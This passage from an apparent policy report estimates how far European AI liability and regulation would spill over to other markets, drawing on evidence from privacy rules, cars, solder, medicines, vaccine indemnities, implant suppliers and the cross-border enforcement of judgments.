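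A reasonable range is 10 to 40%, with a best guess of about 20%. The top of the range comes from the banners, which are the cheapest kind of compliance. The bottom is above zero because some companies still give everyone European rights years later. It is low because, in the one study that followed tracking outside the law's reach over time, the cuts disappeared within six months. The range excludes the 75% figure because that figure counts a policy that gives nobody new rights the same as one that gives them to everyone.

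In the ten-billion-dollar example, the safeguards that a European reform made worthwhile prevented $170 million of expected harm if the developer applied them worldwide, and $34 million if it applied them only in Europe. If the spillover is the chance that the developer applies them worldwide, a 20% spillover means they prevent $61 million of expected harm on average. Across the whole range, they prevent $48 million to $88 million. At 20%, the Brussels effect would nearly double the benefit of the European rule but still achieve only just over a third of the possible gain. It would not change φ, because the people it protects gain no claim against the developer.

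### Why a model's training is harder to vary by country

A website can estimate each visitor's country from their internet address and load trackers or leave them out accordingly. The company also stores each user's data in separate records, so it can honour a German's deletion request and refuse an Indian's without rebuilding anything.

Changes made in training are harder to limit to one market, because the same trained model answers everyone and a second version would need its own training. Frankenreiter points out about his own results that even on the web, changes to a site's basic design spread more easily than changes to users' rights. A site can limit a deletion right to Europeans with one sentence, but if it removes an outside company's tool from its pages, the tool is gone for everybody. His study of policies would have missed these design changes.

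Websites and AI developers also have different incentives. Advertising makes tracking profitable, so a website loses revenue every time it extends European protection to another visitor. Training a model to refuse only the most dangerous requests may lose a developer very little business, so it would gain little by removing that safeguard outside Europe.

The range of 10 to 40% therefore suits the parts of an AI service that work like privacy settings, including filters, account checks, terms of service and complaint procedures. It may be too low for filters against attacks that can cross borders, because a regulator can ask for those filters to apply worldwide. For safeguards built into training, it is probably a minimum. In his ProMarket article, Frankenreiter suggests that companies may find it easier to customise digital products than physical ones such as cars. A trained model is digital,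 but it resembles a car design in that most of the cost of a second version comes before any customer uses it.

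## Evidence from cars, chemicals and other products

The cost of designing a second version of a product doesn't alone determine whether companies sell one design everywhere. Car makers often haven't sold a single safe design in every country, whereas electronics makers changed their products worldwide to satisfy a European rule about solder.

### Exhaust fumes and solder

The political scientist David Vogel coined the phrase "California effect" in the 1990s, with car emissions as his main example. California began limiting exhaust fumes in the 1960s. In 1967 Congress barred states other than California from writing their own limits, but since 1977 they have been able to adopt California's instead of the federal ones. Congress raised the national standards roughly to California's level in 1990. California then tightened its limits again, and New York and Massachusetts adopted the new limits.

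Cars took longer to converge on common emissions standards than the laws did. For years manufacturers built one version for California and a cheaper one for the other 49 states. In 1998, with more states threatening to adopt California's limits, they agreed to sell cars cleaner than federal law required, in the Northeast from the 1999 model year and nationwide from 2001. In return, most north-eastern states temporarily gave up California's rules.

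Cleaner cars took even longer to cross the Atlantic. Most new American cars have had catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, since the mid-1970s. German companies fitted them to cars for America but left them off most cars for Germany until well into the 1980s, and European law did not in effect require them on all new cars until 1993. Each converter cost money, and few European filling stations sold the unleaded petrol it needs. The American rules still helped indirectly, because German car makers already had the technology and so accepted strict European limits that French and Italian makers of small cars resisted.

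The EU's limits on hazardous substances in electronics spread much faster. Since July 2006 the EU has banned all but traces of lead, mercury, cadmium and three other substances from most electronic goods. Manufacturers, which used to attach parts to circuit boards with tin-lead solder, switched to lead-free solder for nearly all consumer electronics, including goods for the United States, which had no national ban. American makers of aircraft and weapons, which the rule did not cover, trusted leaded solder more. But suppliers had stopped selling many parts with leaded coatings, so some of these makers paid contractors to add them.

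Keeping both leaded and lead-free parts would have required separate stocks and production lines, and one leaded part could make a whole shipment illegal in Europe. Such mistakes could be expensive. In 2001, Dutch officials stopped 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles because their cables contained too much cadmium, and Sony then imposed limits on its suppliers worldwide. Nearly all phones and computers sold outside Europe probably came to meet the European rule too.

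### Weaker versions of the same car

Global NCAP, a British charity, crash-tests cars, rates them from zero to five stars, and supports regional programmes such as Latin NCAP. Manufacturers let safety lag in poorer markets to keep prices down, according to Daily News' *This crash testing organisation is slowly narrowing the global safety gap* (2024). The ratings show how much some models differed in safety.

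| Car | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan March, sold in Europe as the Micra | Latin America: two stars | Europe: four stars |
| Suzuki Swift | India, 2014: zero stars | Europe, 2010: five stars |
| Hyundai i20 | India, 2022: three stars | Europe, 2016: four stars |
| Citroën Basalt | Latin America, 2025: zero stars | India: four stars |

In 2013 a Global NCAP engineer pointed out that the two Nissans looked identical to buyers, according to *Safety gains aren't global* by the IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers. The Indian Swift had no airbags (IIHS, *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short*). BW Autoworld's *Why Indian Lives Are Less Valuable Than Europeans?* gives the ratings for the i20 and reports that India's transport minister accused some car makers of double standards.

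Star ratings from different programmes and years are only roughly comparable, because the tests differ. In 2020 Global NCAP avoided this problem by crashing a new Nissan Hardbody, one of the best-selling pick-ups in Africa, into a second-hand Nissan Navara pick-up built in Europe in 2015. The driver of the new truck would probably have died, while the driver of the used one would probably have walked away.

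Most of these gaps came from equipment that a factory can fit or leave out. The Basalt sold in Latin America is made in Brazil and shares its platform with the Indian one, but it has fewer airbags (DriveSpark, *Citroen Basalt Scores 0 Star Rating Under Latin NCAP*, 2025). The Datsun Go, which Nissan launched in India in 2014, was instead a separate, cheap design, and the head of Global NCAP thought its body was too weak for an airbag to help.

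European law did little by itself to close the gap. Europe has required new models to pass a frontal crash test since 1998, yet Suzuki was still selling the Swift in India without airbags in 2014.

Publicity led some companies to stop selling unsafe cars. In January 2014 Volkswagen stopped selling the Polo without airbags in India when Global NCAP published the car's zero-star result, and a version with two airbags scored four stars. Two years later Nissan announced that it would stop making the Tsuru, a zero-star car that it sold in Mexico (RoadSafe, *Global NCAP's Car to Car Test Demonstrates Zero Star Double Standard*). But Mexico adopted minimum safety rules the same year, so publicity may not have been the only reason for Nissan's decision.

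By contrast, Suzuki and the Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance, which makes the Renault Kwid and owns the Datsun brand, did not respond to criticism of their cars, according to Autocar's *NCAP calls out global safety disparity*. In 2016 a road safety campaigner proposed a voluntary agreement to meet UN crash standards in every market by 2020, as Auto Express' *Shocking double standards on safety have to be eliminated* reports. The Basalt's zero-star rating in 2025 suggests that voluntary action has not been enough. The Grand i10 that Hyundai sells in Africa also scored zero and does not have stability control as standard (Global NCAP, *Hyundai falls short with zero star result in Africa*).

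Local law did more. Brazil made front airbags compulsory on all new cars in 2014. India began requiring crash tests for new models in 2017, extended them to existing models in 2019 and then made two front airbags compulsory. The Indian tests follow UN regulations that Europe also uses, so the European standard eventually reached Indian drivers, but only because India's government adopted it. For crash protection, the de facto Brussels effect was close to zero.

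### CE marks and copied liability law

A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets the EU's safety rules. Those rules set goals and let the manufacturer choose how to reach them. They apply to goods imported into the EU but not to goods exported from it, so a European factory may legally make a version for Africa that does not meet them.

In an appendix on product safety, Siegmann and Anderljung find that EU rules have strongly influenced foreign law. China's own safety mark, introduced in 2003, resembles the European one, and New Zealand wrote the EU's marking standards into its law, mainly to help its exporters. The EU also has agreements with countries including Canada, Australia and Switzerland to accept one another's safety assessments, which rewards governments for matching European standards.

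Their evidence that companies changed products outside Europe is weaker. They cite Australian wine producers, who chose to meet EU requirements that were stricter than Australia's. This is a Brussels effect only if the producers also changed the wine they sold at home, which the example doesn't show. The CE mark is a better case. New Zealand has no national safety mark and its shoppers are wary of Asian imports, so the European mark has become a sign of quality there. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to sell the European version there.

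The EU's 1985 product liability law spread widely too. Australia, China, Taiwan and Japan adopted laws modelled on it between 1992 and 1995, and Malaysia, Indonesia and South Korea followed by 2000. Siegmann and Anderljung say these governments preferred it to American law because it is shorter and clearer, and because it costs companies less, since claims are harder to win and awards are smaller. Victims rarely used the law even in Europe, so the copies probably added very little to φ, the share of harm that a company expects to pay for. The 2024 directive is more generous to victims, which may make it less attractive to copy.

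### What Volkswagen paid in America and Europe

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut emissions only during the test. About 11 million cars had it, according to Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025*. Some 8.5 million of the owners were in Europe (MotorwayAmerica, *VW diesel owners in U.S. to get as much as $10,000*, 2016), and Volkswagen had sold about 550,000 of the cars in the United States. Volkswagen is a German company, but American law cost it far more than the law at home did.

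| Country | Owners covered | Payment per owner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 88% of about 550,000 cars | $5,100 to $10,000, on top of the car's value |
| Germany | About 260,000 | €1,350 to €6,257 |
| England and Wales | About 91,000 | About £2,100 on average |
| Netherlands | More than 100,000 | €300 to €2,500 |
| Italy | 46,740 | About €920 on average |
| Spain | None yet | Nothing yet, after ten years in court |
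| Portugal | None of 125,000 | Nothing |

The American range comes from Insurance Journal (2020). The share of cars comes from the FTC's *Final Status Report on Consumer Compensation* (2020), which concludes that the payments were enough to compensate buyers fully. The consumer federation vzbv (2020) negotiated the German settlement. DW's *VW pays millions in 'Dieselgate' settlement in Britain* (2022) and DutchNews' *Volkswagen settles dieselgate claims in the Netherlands* (2025) give the British and Dutch terms. The other figures are from *Italian drivers win on Dieselgate* (2026) by Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations that sued Volkswagen in four countries.

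European owners had few ways to combine their claims, and European rules on switch-off software were less clear than American ones (Insurance Journal, *How U.S. and EU Differ in Handling Volkswagen Diesel Scandal*, 2016). Volkswagen still maintains that the software was unlawful only in the United States, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2022. In 2021 an Italian court ordered Volkswagen to pay more than 63,000 owners €3,300 each (Euroconsumers, *Dieselgate*), but three years later their organisation settled for €550 to €1,100 per car.

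The scandal cost Volkswagen far more per car in America than in Europe. The American settlement of 2016 was worth $25 billion, according to Carrier Management (2020), or about $45,000 per car. The whole scandal cost the company more than $34 billion, according to *Ten Years After Dieselgate* by the ICCT, the research organisation whose road tests exposed it. That leaves roughly $9 billion for every other country and for later American penalties. Even if Volkswagen had spent all of it in Europe, including on repairs and lawyers, it would have spent about $1,100 per car there, a fortieth of the American figure. The gap in what owners gained is smaller, because much of the American money bought back their cars.

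The German settlement paid owners 15% of the purchase price on average. *VW reaches $25 million dieselgate settlement in Austria* (The Jordan Times) cites an estimate by Austria's consumer association that the cars had lost 20% of their value. On that estimate, German owners in the settlement recovered roughly three quarters of their loss. They were only about a ninth of all German owners, so the settlement covered about 8% of the total loss. Individual lawsuits would raise this figure. The ten-billion-dollar example assumed that European victims would recover 10% of their losses. Volkswagen paid on 88% of the American cars, and if European victims recovered that share of their losses, φ in the example would rise from 0.16 to 0.32 and expected harm would halve. The 88% is an upper limit, because victims of AI are much harder to identify than the registered owners of cars.

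### Victims who never bought the car

The settlements in the table compensated buyers, but the fumes also harmed other people. *Public health impacts of excess NOx emissions from Volkswagen diesel passenger vehicles* (Chossière and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the excess emissions of 2.6 million cars sold in Germany caused about 1,200 early deaths in Europe up to 2015. About 60% of the cost of those deaths fell outside Germany. *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* (Barrett, Speth and colleagues, 2015) estimated that the American cars caused about 59 early deaths. It covered some 482,000 cars (MIT News), so the European toll per car was nearly four times as high.

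In the United States, Volkswagen agreed to spend $4.7 billion on reducing pollution and cleaner vehicles, according to the FTC. Barrett and colleagues valued the deaths at $450 million, about a tenth of that. In Europe, the settlements with car owners gave nothing to someone in Poland or France who fell ill from the exhaust of German cars. That person was in much the same position as the patient in Leipzig, who was harmed by a model she never used.

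Volkswagen had installed the software in American cars too, even though American law turned out to be so expensive. According to its annual report, managers still expected in the summer of 2015 that costs would be similar to those in earlier cases at other car makers, partly because a law firm had advised them that American regulators had settled such cases amicably. Fortune (2025) reports that French prosecutors cite a 2021 expert report describing a "cost-benefit" strategy approved by management. Volkswagen denies fraud. If the managers did weigh the costs, they used a value of φ far below the one they later faced. A company's conduct depends on the value it expects, so a large American judgment against an AI developer might deter others more than a change in the wording of the law.

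### Liability and spending on research

Car makers had strong reasons to avoid the costs Volkswagen faced, but one company's scandal can't show how liability affects ordinary spending. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) studied American manufacturers with different expected liability costs, using data from 1980 to 1984. Liability raised a company's research intensity (its research spending relative to its size) by 15% at the average cost, but reduced it at very high costs. The effect was stronger for research on products than on production processes, as one would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid claims. But research spending also pays for features unrelated to safety.

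Later work partly confirms this. Galasso and Luo (2017), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. The fall came mainly from inventors in the states that had changed their law, although devices sell nationwide. If AI developers also respond mostly to the law where they work, European liability will affect Californian companies less than φ implies. But frontier developers employ lawyers to follow European law, so they probably respond to foreign law more than the average inventor does. Their φ is also low at present, and in Viscusi and Moore's data, increases in liability from a low level went with more research. Galasso and Luo's study of medical implants, *When does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examines the opposite danger, that liability discourages innovation.

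The evidence on safety itself is weaker. A 2021 review, which Siegmann and Anderljung cite, found only limited and inconclusive evidence that companies take more precautions after liability law becomes stricter.

### Which safer designs spread

Lead-free solder spread because the same parts went into everyone's products. Supplying both leaded and lead-free parts cost more than switching to the new solder, and most buyers never noticed the change. Airbags and catalytic converters, by contrast, added to the cost of every car, and factories could easily leave them out. Car makers often had separate factories for India and Brazil, where buyers watched the price closely and could not tell how a car would perform in a crash until somebody tested it.

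A safeguard trained into an AI model is more like the solder, while a filter that the developer can turn off for one country is more like an airbag. Even trained-in safeguards may not reach poorer countries, because a company that expects enough sales there may design a cheaper product for them from the start, as with the Datsun Go. Developers already train models of several sizes, and one meant mainly for India could receive less safety work.

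The spillover was nearly complete for solder and close to zero for airbags. The airbag result suggests that spillover for filters is in the lower half of the 10 to 40% range from data protection. For trained-in safeguards that cost little to run, 60 to 90% is a reasonable guess if the developer sells the same model everywhere. In the ten-billion-dollar example, the European reform would prevent about $136 million of expected harm at 75% spillover, compared with $61 million at the 20% that fits privacy settings.

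## Evidence from medicines

The effects of market access conditions and liability are easier to tell apart for medicines, because a regulator has to approve a drug before anyone may sell it, and patients can claim compensation only after the drug has harmed them.

### How American approval reaches other countries

Thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957, caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company applying to sell it in the US for better safety data. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug works, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Until then they had to show only that a drug was safe, and could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time.

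The law covers only drugs sold in the United States. But Americans account for over 40% of the world's spending on medicines, so a company developing a new drug usually plans its main trials to satisfy the FDA. Those trials are so expensive that companies avoid running them twice, and regulators elsewhere receive largely the same evidence. The inspector general of the US health department found that 80% of the drug applications approved in fiscal year 2008 contained data from foreign trials, and that more than half of the people in the trials were outside the United States. A Polish hospital that enrols patients for such a trial has to keep records to a standard the FDA accepts, although FDA inspectors had visited only 0.7% of foreign sites.

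The FDA also inspects foreign factories, which in 2019 made up 72% of the plants supplying active ingredients for American medicines. In 2008 it blocked more than 30 drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, and in 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs and agreed to pay $500 million. But a manufacturer can keep its best production lines for the strictest market. The economist Roger Bate and his colleagues tested 1,470 antibiotic and tuberculosis samples labelled as Indian-made. About 11% failed a basic test of their active ingredient. Under-dosed pills were more common among unregistered products in Africa than in India or the middle-income countries studied.

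Other governments also moved towards common requirements. In 1990, regulators and drug industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded a body to harmonise them. It agreed a standard for running trials in 1996 and later a common format for applications. China, Brazil and South Korea have since joined. American law was not the only cause of these changes, since European governments had their own reason to legislate after thalidomide and helped write the common standards.

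The FDA's requirements for evidence on a new drug probably carry over almost completely to other countries, since there is normally one set of main trials. Its manufacturing standards carry over much less, because a factory can make a good batch for Chicago and a worse one for Lagos. Nobody has measured the FDA's overall influence abroad as a single percentage.

### The cost in delayed access

At first the stricter rules made Americans wait longer for new drugs. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs introduced in Britain and the United States from 1962 to 1971, and found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that new drugs reaching Americans had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it, and he attributed the whole fall to the law.

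American drug rules probably caused only part of the fall in research productivity during the 1960s. Using Britain as a comparison, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America over the decade, but also about threefold in Britain. On those figures, the American rules roughly halved the productivity of research.

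The number of lives lost to delay is harder to establish. Wardell estimated that America's delay in approving beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs, caused about 10,000 deaths a year. But practolol, one of the beta-blockers that British patients received first, was found to damage the eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

Much of the delay came from a slow regulator rather than a strict rule. After Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in 1992, the agency hired more reviewers but still required proof that a drug works. From 2001 to 2010 its median total review time was 322 days, against 366 at the EU's medicines agency, and the FDA was first to approve 64% of the drugs that both agencies approved.

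Smaller markets that add their own conditions tend to get drugs later. Japan long wanted trials on Japanese patients, and in the mid-2000s its government estimated that new drugs arrived there about two and a half years later than in the United States. A company will design its trials around the FDA's requirements, but it may delay or skip the extra trial a smaller country wants.

### What Vioxx users recovered

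Vioxx, a painkiller made by the American company Merck, shows how differently liability treats people harmed by the same product. Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a study found that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke in patients who took it for more than 18 months. More than 20 million Americans had used it by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck's Vioxx tactic pays off*.

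| Country | Total settlement | Per resident | Individual awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | US$4.85 billion | About US$16 | US$100,000 on average, before legal fees |
| Canada | C$21.8 million to C$36.9 million | C$0.63 to C$1.06 | At most C$5,000 for a stroke; heart attacks assessed individually |
| Australia | A$497,500 | About 2 cents | At most A$4,629 |

The American figures come from the ABA Journal's *$4.85B Vioxx Settlement to End Merck’s $600M Annual Legal Fees*. Merck (2012) announced the Canadian total, which includes C$6 million for lawyers and C$3.5 million for provincial and territorial governments, leaving users to share between C$11.3 million and C$26.4 million. The Australian figures come from *Peterson v Merck Sharp & Dohme (Aust) Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2015), the Federal Court of Australia judgment approving the settlement. The comparison per resident is rough because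 the share of people who took Vioxx differed between countries, but no plausible difference in use would explain a gap of about a thousand to one between America and Australia.

Merck settled in America because it faced 26,600 lawsuits on behalf of about 47,000 groups of claimants (Fortune 2007) and was spending $600 million a year on its defence. A jury had also awarded $253.5 million in a single case in 2005. In Australia the lead claimant, Graeme Peterson, won at first, but Merck got the judgment overturned on appeal in October 2011, according to Mondaq. Peterson had failed to prove that Vioxx caused his own heart attack, and he now owed Merck legal costs. The judge who reviewed the Australian settlement inferred that these costs far exceeded it. He thought it "inconceivable" that a well-advised heart attack victim would regard the settlement's top award as adequate, but he approved it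 because nobody else had offered to take over as lead claimant and the group would otherwise have received nothing.

Foreign users of Vioxx could not easily sue Merck in American courts. New Jersey's courts dismissed claims by British users, and a federal court in New Orleans dismissed class actions for French and Italian users, on the ground that they should sue at home. Merck paid $830 million to settle American shareholders' claims that it had misled them about Vioxx (Merck, 2016), over 22 times the maximum it agreed to pay for all claims in Canada.

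Even American victims probably recovered only a modest part of their losses. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The settlement comes to $35,000 to $55,000 per case. The ten-billion-dollar example assumes that victims at home recover 30% of their losses. That would be right only if the average case cost the victim $115,000 to $185,000, though many cases were fatal.

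The example also assumed high recovery rates for foreigners, with European victims recovering 10% of their losses and victims elsewhere 5%. If they instead recovered a fifteenth of the home rate, which is the most Canadians recovered per resident, all of them would get 2%. φ would then fall from 0.16 to 0.13, and expected harm would rise from $625 million to $758 million.

The withdrawal still protected Australians, because it covered their country too. Merck sold the same drug in both countries and made one decision for both, so American legal pressure also protected people who could claim almost nothing themselves.

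### How vaccine makers avoided liability

Governments can also take on a manufacturer's liability in exchange for supply. Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had little time to find rare side effects and could not buy ordinary insurance, so they asked governments to indemnify them. Citizens could still sue the manufacturer, but the government would pay the compensation. By August 2020, most of the countries AstraZeneca had agreed to supply had granted it protection from liability claims (Aripaka 2020, *AstraZeneca Gets Protection from Future Product Liability Claims for COVID Vaccine*). An executive told Reuters that the company "simply cannot take the risk" of side effects emerging years later.

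The EU's first COVID-19 vaccine deals suggest that manufacturers charged more when they bore more liability. AstraZeneca charged about €2.50 a dose and had to pay legal costs only up to a threshold, while Sanofi charged about €10 and got no waiver (World Economic Forum, *COVID-19*, 2020). The waiver explains only part of the difference, because AstraZeneca had also promised not to profit from its vaccine during the pandemic. Liability then delayed the EU's talks with Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson (Carrier Management, 2020), and the Pfizer contract left the member states responsible for most claims. Britain and the United States, which had accepted liability early, were among the first to conclude their deals (Fortune, 2021).

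Pfizer asked for more than its competitors. It wanted governments to pay even when the company itself had been negligent, and it asked Argentina and Brazil to put up state assets, such as embassy buildings, as security. The Buenos Aires Times' *‘Held to ransom’* (2021) reports that Argentina's Congress passed a law in October 2020 that allowed indemnities but kept companies liable for negligence. The government also agreed to buy international insurance, but it refused to pledge state assets, and the talks failed. An official said that Argentina should not have to pay for a mistake such as Pfizer letting a shipment grow too warm.

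Argentina conceded about six months later. In early July 2021, after more than 95,000 Covid-19 deaths, the government announced a decree that softened the negligence clauses, removed a reference to "fraudulent maneuvers" and created a compensation fund (Euronews, 2021). Later that month, it signed a contract for 20 million doses (Buenos Aires Times, *Argentina's government signs deal with Pfizer for 20 million Covid-19 vaccines*, 2021).

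Brazil's consumer law would have made vaccine makers strictly liable. Its health ministry rejected Pfizer's terms as "abusive" in January 2021, but a new law in March allowed the state to take over the risk (Kung, Sakamoto and colleagues, *New Brazilian legislation on civil liability for adverse Covid-19 post-vaccination events*, 2021). Brazil ordered 100 million Pfizer doses the same month. South Africa did a little better, getting Pfizer to drop its demand for state assets, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Pfizer backs down over "unreasonable" terms in South Africa vaccine deal* (2021).

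India held out against the companies' demand for legal protection. Two months after it dropped its requirement of local trials for vaccines that rich countries had approved, none of the American doses had arrived because of this dispute (Prothom Alo's *Legal wrangles hold up US vaccine donations to India*). The government then decided not to buy from Pfizer or Moderna. By then Indian factories were producing plenty of cheaper vaccine, and an official asked why India should accept the companies' conditions (Gulf Times' *India not to buy Pfizer and Moderna vaccines*).

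People with no government able to sign an indemnity did worst. The international vaccine programme COVAX set aside a reserve of doses for refugees and people in conflict zones, and asked manufacturers to waive their demands for indemnity on those doses. Several eventually agreed, but Pfizer and Moderna did not, according to *The COVAX Humanitarian Buffer for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2022), a review by the American health research organisation KFF. The reserve delivered about 2.5 million of a possible 70 million doses, although shortages of vaccine and money also held it back.

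A company with a scarce product can therefore negotiate its way out of foreign liability, and a country's ability to refuse depends on whether it has a substitute. If every government outside the home country in the ten-billion-dollar example waived its citizens' claims, φ would fall from 0.16 to 0.12. The developer would spend $29 million less on safety, and expected harm would rise from $625 million to $833 million.

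Frontier developers are in a weaker bargaining position than Pfizer was in 2021. Several companies sell comparable models, so a government that loses one still has others. Most customers are also private, so a government could not waive liability in a purchase contract and would have to change the law, as Argentina did. Most importantly, Pfizer could avoid Argentine claims by not selling in Argentina. A developer that left Germany could still face a claim from the patient in Leipzig, because the criminal might have used an account in Canada. Developers have already made the threat to leave credible by withholding some models from Europe, but it is strongest against liability for harm to their own customers.

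In the bargaining, governments kept more of their approval requirements than of their liability rules. Brazil's law let the state take over the risk only for vaccines that its own regulator had registered or authorised for emergency use. India made a real concession by waiving local trials, but it still required the vaccines to have passed a review in another country.

### When suppliers of medical implants withdrew

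Liability can also make a company stop selling a product instead of making it safer. *When does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* studies a case of this in the United States. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied about five cents' worth of material for each joint. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. It had earned only a few thousand dollars from the material.

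DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In a survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to serve implant makers, citing lawsuits as the main reason. A simple model explains why. Suppose the most any implant maker would pay for a unit of material is 1, and each unit sold brings the supplier an expected legal cost of *l*. The supplier's most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2, so it passes on half of the legal cost and loses some customers. Once *l* exceeds 1, no price is profitable, so it stops selling to implant makers but still sells to everyone else.

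Galasso and Luo tested the effect on 46,645 American medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995. They compared device types that were mostly implants with other types, before and after 1990, and left out jaw and breast implants so that those products' failures would not drive the result. Patenting of implants fell by 36% relative to other devices. The gap opened in 1990 and widened each year as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for the riskiest class of implant fell by about half. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, since implants were a tiny part of their business.

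Neither a loss of patient confidence in implants nor implant makers' fear of being sued themselves explains the pattern well. The number of implant operations did not clearly fall, and patenting by foreign implant makers, who faced the same American customers and courts, held up much better. Foreign makers could buy from suppliers with few assets or sales in the United States, which had less to fear from American lawsuits.

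Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, a figure that does not fully account for injuries those devices would have caused. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that took no part in designing or making implants, and patenting recovered within four or five years but never made up for the earlier loss. The later *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo 2026) finds a narrower effect when patients sue the device makers themselves. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories facing lawsuits, but the decline did not spread to other categories, and patenting did not slow.

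A frontier developer resembles DuPont when a small European company builds a medical chatbot on its model. If the chatbot's mistake harms patients and the company goes bankrupt, the Product Liability Directive lets them seek compensation from the developer, which may have earned a few hundred euros from the company. The developer's easiest response would be to forbid medical uses in Europe. That would spare some patients bad advice but deprive others of good advice, and it would not make the model safer anywhere else.

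The same response would not help against the Leipzig claim, because the risk of cyberattacks does not come from any single group of customers. Foreign liability is therefore more likely to make developers build safer models when any user could cause the harm, and more likely to make them withdraw when the harm is confined to one risky line of business.

### Why a model is harder to approve than a drug

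A drug's active substance stays the same after testing, so one set of trials can support decisions in many countries for decades. Developers replace or update frontier models within months, and they also change the filters and instructions around them. By the end of a trial lasting several years, nobody would still be using the model that was tested.

Drug regulators also know what they are measuring. In a trial, researchers give one group the drug and another a placebo, and count heart attacks or deaths in each. Even so, Vioxx was on sale for five years before a trial settled the question of its risk. No regulator has an equivalent measure of how much a model raises the chance of a successful attack on a clinic. Criminals also look for wording that gets past a model's refusals, a problem drug trials do not have, so a model that passes a test in March may fail against a new trick in April.

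The EU also has less leverage than the FDA, because Europe's share of spending on AI is probably less than half of America's share of spending on medicines. A European test of the model itself could still benefit users everywhere, but only if it measured the right thing.

In the ten-billion-dollar example, a European rule made the developer spend another $183 million on safety, which cut expected harm from $625 million to $100 million. This assumes that every extra dollar reduced the risk. If half the extra money went on tests and paperwork that did not reduce the risk, expected harm would be about $250 million.

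## Collecting fines and judgments across borders

A German court can order a Californian developer to pay a patient in Leipzig €400,000, but German bailiffs can't seize anything in San Francisco. If the developer refuses to pay, she has to find property it owns in Europe or persuade an American court to enforce the German judgment.

### From filing to judgment

EU law mostly lets each member country decide when its courts can hear claims against companies based outside the EU. Germany's rule lets the patient sue in Leipzig even if the developer has no German office. Customers can sue more easily, because EU law lets them use their home courts against any foreign company that directs its business at their country. In England, a claimant without a consumer contract usually needs the court's permission to sue a company abroad. She has to show that she has an arguable case, that the claim has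 a link to England, such as damage suffered there, and that England is the proper place for the trial.

The patient's court papers then go to California through official channels created by a 1965 treaty, which can take months. If the developer ignores them, the German court would probably give judgment against it by default, and the developer could later argue in an American court that the German court had no authority over it. It generally loses that argument if it defends the case on its merits in Leipzig.

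Once the patient has a judgment, she can enforce it anywhere in the EU, even though the defendant is American. OpenAI and Anthropic both serve European users through Irish subsidiaries, so she could ask an Irish court to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary or any fees the subsidiary owes the parent.

### What American courts will enforce

If the developer owns nothing in Europe, the patient has to enforce the judgment in California. The United States has no treaty with Germany on enforcing judgments, so state law applies. California, like most states, has adopted a uniform statute under which its courts don't retry the case and must recognise a final foreign judgment for a sum of money unless it falls under a listed exception, such as fraud or an unfair court system.

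The patient's most serious obstacle is showing that the foreign court had proper authority over the defendant. American courts usually look for a real connection between the defendant and the foreign court's country. If the criminal bought his subscription in Germany, the connection is fairly strong. If he used a Canadian account, the German court could still hear the case because the injury happened in Leipzig, but a Californian judge might not consider that enough.

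Since 2010, a federal statute has also barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet American standards for protecting free speech. Someone abroad whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime may therefore win a defamation suit at home but be unable to collect the damages in California.

Fines are harder to collect than any of these judgments, because the uniform statute excludes them. The exclusion follows an old rule that courts don't enforce another country's penal laws. In 1892 the US Supreme Court held that a law is penal if its purpose is to punish an offence against the state, but not if its purpose is to give a private person a remedy. In 2016 a federal appeals court in California held that a €2 million French award was not a penalty, even though it grew with each violation of a court order, partly because the money went to the claimant. US courts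 can therefore enforce compensation that a developer owes to victims, but generally not a fine it owes to a European treasury.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make civil judgments easier to enforce abroad. It binds the EU countries except Denmark, the United Kingdom since July 2025, Ukraine, Uruguay and a few smaller states such as Albania and Montenegro. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it. US ratification might not help the Leipzig patient much. For physical injuries, the convention mainly covers cases where the act or omission that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the judgment, and the developer would argue that it made its decisions about filters in California. The convention also excludes fines, defamation and privacy.

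### Clearview AI and a hundred million euros in fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, has collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells police forces a tool for searching them. It has no office in Europe. Regulators there fined it under data protection law five times in two and a half years, and once more for disobeying an order.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
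| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million (under appeal) |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the 2022 order | 2023 | €5.2 million |
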